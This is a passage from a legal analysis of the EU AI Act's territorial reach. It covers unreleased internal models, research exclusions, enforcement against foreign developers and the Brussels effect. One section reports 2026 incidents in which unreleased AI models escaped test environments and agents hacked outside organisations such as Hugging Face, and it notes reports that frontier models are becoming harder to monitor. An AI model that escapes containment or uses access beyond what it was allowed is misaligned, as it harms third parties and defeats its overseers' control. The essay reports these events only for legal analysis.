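The first route is the strongest because it follows the text as written, and the same rule covers a German employer that writes its own hiring software. The second has a serious weakness, which Pistillo acknowledges. If using a system in one's own business counts as "placing on the market", that term barely differs from "putting into service". The third works better if the deployer is the company or its European subsidiary rather than the engineer, who normally uses a system under an employer's authority.

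All four routes concern AI systems, which limits their effect. An internal coding assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, so being in scope would impose few duties on its developer. The duties that matter for a very capable internal model, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, apply to providers of general-purpose models. The Act covers those models only when someone places them on the market, and the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

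Pistillo relies on recital 97, under which a model built into its provider's own system counts as placed on the market once that system is in service. A model needs software, permissions and access to other tools before it can write and run code, so a developer normally has to build it into a system to make it useful. He adds that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable ones.

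The same recital contains the best argument against Pistillo, which he mentions only in a footnote. It says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. A model that summarises the minutes of staff meetings would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a model that writes much of the training code for a company's next commercial model would. The company could say that its engineers would have managed without it, but this becomes less believable as the model does more of the work. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models lend some support to Pistillo's view, since they list certain internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market.

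Developers who object that a recital is too weak a basis for treating the model as placed on the market can't then rely on the same recital for the exception. They would do better to rely on Article 3(63), which is binding, but it applies only until the model is placed on the market, so it doesn't determine when that happens.

### Is AI research "scientific research"?

A developer could also argue that a model it uses only for AI research is exempt under Article 2(6). Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow, because recital 25 covers "product-oriented" research separately and exempts it only until the resulting system is put into service or placed on the market. To distinguish the two kinds of research, he looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction.

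Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific work related to developing a product or further developing a substance, such as scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo takes two criteria from these definitions, scale and purpose. Studying a small model deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal would count as scientific, and so would most work on how neural networks compute their answers. Finding better ways to use computer chips for training would be product-oriented, as would finding a training method that fixes weaknesses in current systems.

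He sees the problems with this himself. Size is a poor test because the Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and purpose is hard to establish because a general discovery about learning may end up in the next product. The GDPR is also an awkward precedent for him, because its recital 159 interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded research. Nothing in the AI Act indicates that courts should prefer the chemicals regulation, and a developer would certainly cite the GDPR.

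The words "sole purpose" support Pistillo's position better than the analogy does. A model that a company uses both for research and for fixing bugs in its products does not qualify for the exclusion, however broadly a court defines science. A general-purpose model will often also fail to qualify because the exclusion covers only models developed specifically for research.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) is only temporary. On Pistillo's reading, it ends when the developer puts the system into service internally, though he concedes that it is unclear exactly which earlier activities it covers. A developer might argue that its staff are still testing the system, which is plausible for a week of trials but much less so once hundreds of engineers depend on the system for their daily work.

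### Two laboratories

Suppose two Californian developers have each built an unreleased general-purpose model into a coding and research system. The first gives access to its engineers in Dublin. The second keeps the model, the staff who use it and all its output outside the EU.

| Question | Access for staff in Dublin | Everything stays abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer put the system into service in the EU? | Probably, for its own use | No |
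| Has it placed the system on the EU market? | Only on a very broad reading | No |
| Is there a deployer in the EU? | Probably, the Dublin office | No |
| Does anyone use the output in the EU? | Yes, if the engineers work with the results there | No |
| Do the duties for general-purpose models apply? | Arguably, unless the exception for purely internal processes applies | No |

The second developer is outside the Act but may struggle to stay outside it. If it uses the system to write software and sells that software in Europe, the code is also output, and on a literal reading of the output rule, customers are using that output in the EU. Even then, the Act would cover only the system, not the model.

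A developer that plans to release its model in the EU is in a different position from both. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the systemic-risk duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release. The two are consistent if a provider has to show, once it releases the model, that it managed the risks throughout development. But on that reading the Commission could do little about a dangerous model while it was still in development, and nothing about one that the developer abandoned before release.

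### When an unreleased model escapes

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". In response, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases, so developers cannot assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. She considers the question especially important for AI that helps create its own successors.

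The Commission has since taken an informal position. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office had asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. An unnamed Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face, the Act "becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

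Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer has put an agent into service when it escapes during a test. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious when Soares interviewed him. He described the Act as product legislation built around placing products on the market and putting them into service, and saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

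The Act's text better supports Scannell's position on a pure testing accident. An effect on the EU market is not one of the grounds in Article 2(1) for applying the Act. Putting into service requires supply for an intended purpose, and nobody intended the model to break into another company. Article 2(8) does not exclude real-world testing, but that doesn't bring the accident within the Act either, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose.

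The Commission's case is stronger if the developer was already using the model internally in the EU, since Pistillo's routes would then apply whether or not the model escaped. It is also stronger if a released model took part, because the provider's duties for that model are not in doubt. According to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but future ones may not be. Soares reports that the Commission has also acknowledged that a report was missing for an earlier escape, in May, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software package repository.

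## Does the Act change what happens outside the EU?

OpenAI and Anthropic, both Californian, are the first real test of whether the EU can enforce the Act against foreign firms. By late November 2026, each had answered two rounds of questions from the Commission, according to 黃 (2026) in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. In the second round, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

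Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has not found either company in breach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risks covers an unreleased model.

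### Fines, representatives and market access

The Act's percentage fines depend on worldwide turnover, so a company that earns little in Europe can still face a large one. National authorities can impose up to

- €35 million or 7% of turnover for a prohibited practice,
- €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, and
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information.

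The maximum fine is the higher figure, or the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. The Commission itself can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test these models and restrict their access to the EU market. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request can alone lead to a fine. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission first used its powers later in August, when it sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

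The threat of losing the EU market affects only companies that want to operate in it. Before August, EU institutions had been pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson who promised to obtain access "if needed" once the new powers began. But if Anthropic had not supplied Mythos to anyone in the EU, it could have answered that the model was not on the EU market.

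Chinese developers may be harder for the Act to reach. Model providers must publish summaries of their training content, but AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. Summaries for older models are not due until August 2027, but that later deadline does not apply to newer models.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. Article 22 requires this before a provider makes a high-risk system available on the EU market. Article 54 does the same for general-purpose models, but exempts open-source ones without systemic risk. The representative checks that the required documents exist, keeps them for ten years and hands them to the authorities on request. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell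 the authorities why. It can be fined for neglecting its own duties, but it does not take over the provider's.

### The firm with nothing to withdraw

None of this works well against a company that comes under the Act only through the output rule. On the wording of Article 22, neither the Indian recruitment firm that ranks CVs for a German employer nor the developer of its system has to appoint a representative. The firm is a deployer, and Article 22 applies only to providers. The developer is a provider, but the duty arises only when a provider makes its system available on the EU market, and the developer has not done so.

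Recital 82 does little to extend the duty. It states that "under all circumstances" someone in the EU should be able to give the authorities information about a system's compliance, but its next sentence again refers to providers that make their systems available in the EU. By contrast, Article 27 of the GDPR generally requires companies that the GDPR covers to appoint a representative in the EU if they have no establishment there.

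A national authority could still fine the Indian firm once the high-risk rules apply, but might struggle to collect the money. Data protection authorities have already run into this problem under the GDPR. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, a US face-recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. An authority also cannot withdraw the Indian firm's system from the EU market, because the system was never on it.

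The German client is probably in the best position to get the contractor to comply. It may not be a deployer under the AI Act, but it is responsible for its applicants' data under the GDPR and can make compliance with both laws a condition of the contract. A contractor that depends on European clients has good reason to agree, whether or not an authority could collect a fine from it.

### Bradford's theory

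EU rules can also spread to places where they have no legal force. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. In Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, and later in a book, she gave five conditions for it:

1. **Market size.** The EU has to be too valuable a market to abandon.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** It needs the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them.
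3. **Strict rules.** It must be willing to demand more than other jurisdictions do.
4. **Inelastic targets.** Whatever it regulates must be unable to move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave.
5. **Non-divisibility.** Running separate versions for different markets must cost a company more than following the strictest rules everywhere.

The Brussels effect is *de facto* when companies choose to apply EU rules worldwide, and *de jure* when other governments copy them. The GDPR had both effects. Crum (2025) recounts in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that Apple and Google adopted the regulation's standards globally, and that it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

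The Act's de facto effect is separate from legal duty, a distinction that Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* also draws. If the Indian firm follows the Act when it ranks applicants for Leipzig, it is obeying a law that applies to it. The de facto effect begins if the firm also follows the Act when it ranks applicants in Mumbai for a client there.

### The 2022 forecast for AI

Two years before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a modified version of Bradford's conditions to the Commission's proposal. They tentatively predicted both forms of the effect for parts of the law. Among high-risk products, they thought companies were most likely to sell EU-compliant versions outside the EU for medical devices, some tools for managing workers, and certain legal technology. They thought this was less likely for credit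 scoring, where markets are more regional.

The first three conditions broadly hold, though enforcement capacity was already a worry in 2021, when the Commission estimated that each member state would need between one and 25 extra staff. Critics called this far too few. The fourth holds better because of the output rule. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that if the Act did not cover imports, buyers could switch to unregulated products at almost no cost. The output rule closes a similar gap for services.

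The fifth is the most doubtful. Siegmann and Anderljung compared developing an AI product to a path that can fork early or late. If a rule affects the training data, a company that wants a separate European version may have to train and maintain two systems, so it has a reason to sell the compliant one everywhere. If the rule requires only a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, the company can show it just in Europe. Even changes to a car's behaviour can be cheap to confine to one market. After a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in the EU and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

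Complying with some of the Act's rules can benefit users outside the EU, but companies can limit other changes to Europe. When a provider documents and assesses a language model to comply with the Act, some of that work also benefits users of the same model in Texas. But the provider can vary safeguards, labels and available features by location. Companies may also limit human oversight to Europe, because extending it worldwide means paying more people.

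Later writers are more doubtful than Siegmann and Anderljung. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. Crum argues that AI's risks are less certain than those of earlier digital services and that its market may be less concentrated in a few large firms. He expects the EU and other governments to borrow from one another.

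The main part of the 2022 forecast cannot be checked yet. It concerned high-risk systems, whose rules do not start until December 2027.

### Who cites the Act?

The most quoted evidence for a de facto effect is a 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of public information from 2,973 companies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it were headquartered outside the EU. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* presents this as a sign that the Act's influence is already spreading worldwide.

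Those percentages work out to roughly 95 foreign companies, about 3% of the sample. About 33 of them, or 35%, are American. The foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based", though visible and significant.

Article 2 can cover these companies even if they are headquartered outside the EU, though Hajdari's article opens by treating them as having no legal obligation to follow the Act. The Act probably covers many of the 95, since the foundation found them concentrated among technology companies and others with strong commercial ties to Europe. The figure therefore mixes companies obeying the law with companies adopting it by choice. To separate them, a researcher would have to check where each company sells its systems and whether it applies the same policy to customers elsewhere.

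Citing a law also doesn't prove that a company complies with it. *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), the main report on this data from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, found that most companies showed little beyond general policies. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% conducted no AI impact assessments. Only 12.4% had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, according to Hajdari. However, a study of public statements misses any company that follows the Act without mentioning it.

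### Products that reach Europe late or not at all

If companies found it too costly to treat Europe separately, they would release the same products everywhere at the same time. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined whether they do, using 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

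When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, developers could use the model through its API immediately, but Europeans waited 71 days for the web app. A company can therefore hold back the consumer version of a product while selling access to the underlying model.

Licences can also divide the market. In its use policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, Meta did not license its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. The restriction did not apply to end users of products containing those models, so the policy would probably not count as the clear exclusion that the Commission now requires of a developer who wants to stay outside the Act.

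The AI Act caused few, if any, of these delays. GovAI counted 68 delayed or withheld releases across the EU and UK and attributed 56 mainly to regulation, above all data-protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act was responsible, but its data ends before the Commission could enforce the rules for models. Delays have also become less common, and companies did not delay or withhold any public model in either market in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that US national-security policy may now be the greater barrier, after American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

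These cases show that companies can treat Europe separately when they have a reason to, but that doesn't mean the AI Act will give them one.

### Laws modelled on the Act

On the de jure effect, CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few countries had copied the EU's law, and named Canada and Brazil as the major economies closest to its approach. Canada's bill has lapsed, but CEPA's article is undated and may have been written before or after that. South Korea has gone further than either by putting a comprehensive AI law into force.

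| Law or bill | Close to the EU text | Main differences | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Extra duties for "high-impact" AI, including in hiring and lending; labels for generated content; a domestic representative for large foreign firms | No list of banned practices; fines of at most 30 million won, under €20,000 | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |
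| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Banned uses, a high-risk category and fines linked to turnover | Broader individual rights; payment to rights holders for works used in training | The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Duties to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems | Left much of the detail to later regulations | Lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session |

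South Korea's law also covers conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This is close to the simple test that the EU's legislators did not adopt, and it means a Korean regulator does not need to ask where anyone used an output. But because the fines are so small, a large foreign company has much less to fear from South Korea than from the EU.

The similarities do not prove copying. Siegmann and Anderljung warned in 2022 that it is hard to tell whether a government was influenced by the EU or was responding to the same problem. Sharing a law's distinctive parts is better evidence of copying than sharing the general idea of regulating riskier systems more strictly, and South Korea left out the EU's best-known feature, its list of bans. The Korean law fits Crum's account of selective borrowing better than Bradford's of a European standard taking over.

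### Is the Act a good model?

*Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, argues that the Act's gaps make it a poor model. It examines nine ways people could use AI to cause harm and finds that the Act gives relatively extensive coverage to only one, state surveillance and oppression. The Act partly covers four others: disinformation, abusive content, fraud and cyberattacks. It barely addresses or leaves out the remaining four: biological and chemical weapons, deliberately created rogue AI, autonomous weapons, and the concentration of power.

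Many of the gaps in the Act are deliberate. The EU already has laws on online platforms, cybersecurity and competition, so its legislators saw no need to repeat them. A country that copies only the AI Act does not get those laws. Elcano concludes that the EU should stop presenting the Act as a ready-made blueprint and treat it as a starting point for discussion.

This is a good reason not to copy the Act word for word, but it is weaker evidence that governments will reject it. They can borrow one part and write the rest themselves, as South Korea did. Elcano also acknowledges that governments will consider other factors, such as whether the Act works and how it affects Europe's AI industry. It notes that India already sees the Act as a source of inspiration, while some civil-society groups in South Africa warn against following European digital rules uncritically.

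The Digital Omnibus has also narrowed one of the gaps Elcano had found, by adding a ban on AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

### Opposition in Washington and the 2026 delays

The US government has been the most powerful opponent of the EU's approach. Its AI Action Plan of summer 2025 aimed to make American AI the global standard with little regulation. Earlier that year, at a summit in Paris, it refused to sign a joint statement on AI that China and all the EU's member states supported. Crum describes pushback against EU digital rules as a prominent part of the US government's message. This opposition makes a federal copy of the Act unlikely and gives American companies a political ally when the Commission tries to enforce the rules against them.

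Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress was a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Such an agreement would be negotiated, so it would not have to follow the EU's text.

The EU's own delays have also divided opinion. Before the Omnibus became law, Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned that postponing key parts of the Act would weaken the EU, whose influence over global standards it considered a core strength. Elcano likewise thought delay made the Act look less effective and postponed the test of whether it works.

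Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis supports both sides. Clear, workable rules are cheaper to follow and more attractive to copy, so extra time could help if the EU uses it to finish the technical standards and guidance. But they saw an advantage in being first, because companies that have paid to meet one set of rules tend to keep using it. The EU has given up part of that advantage on high-risk systems, because its rules for hiring and credit will start almost two years after South Korea's duties for high-impact AI began.
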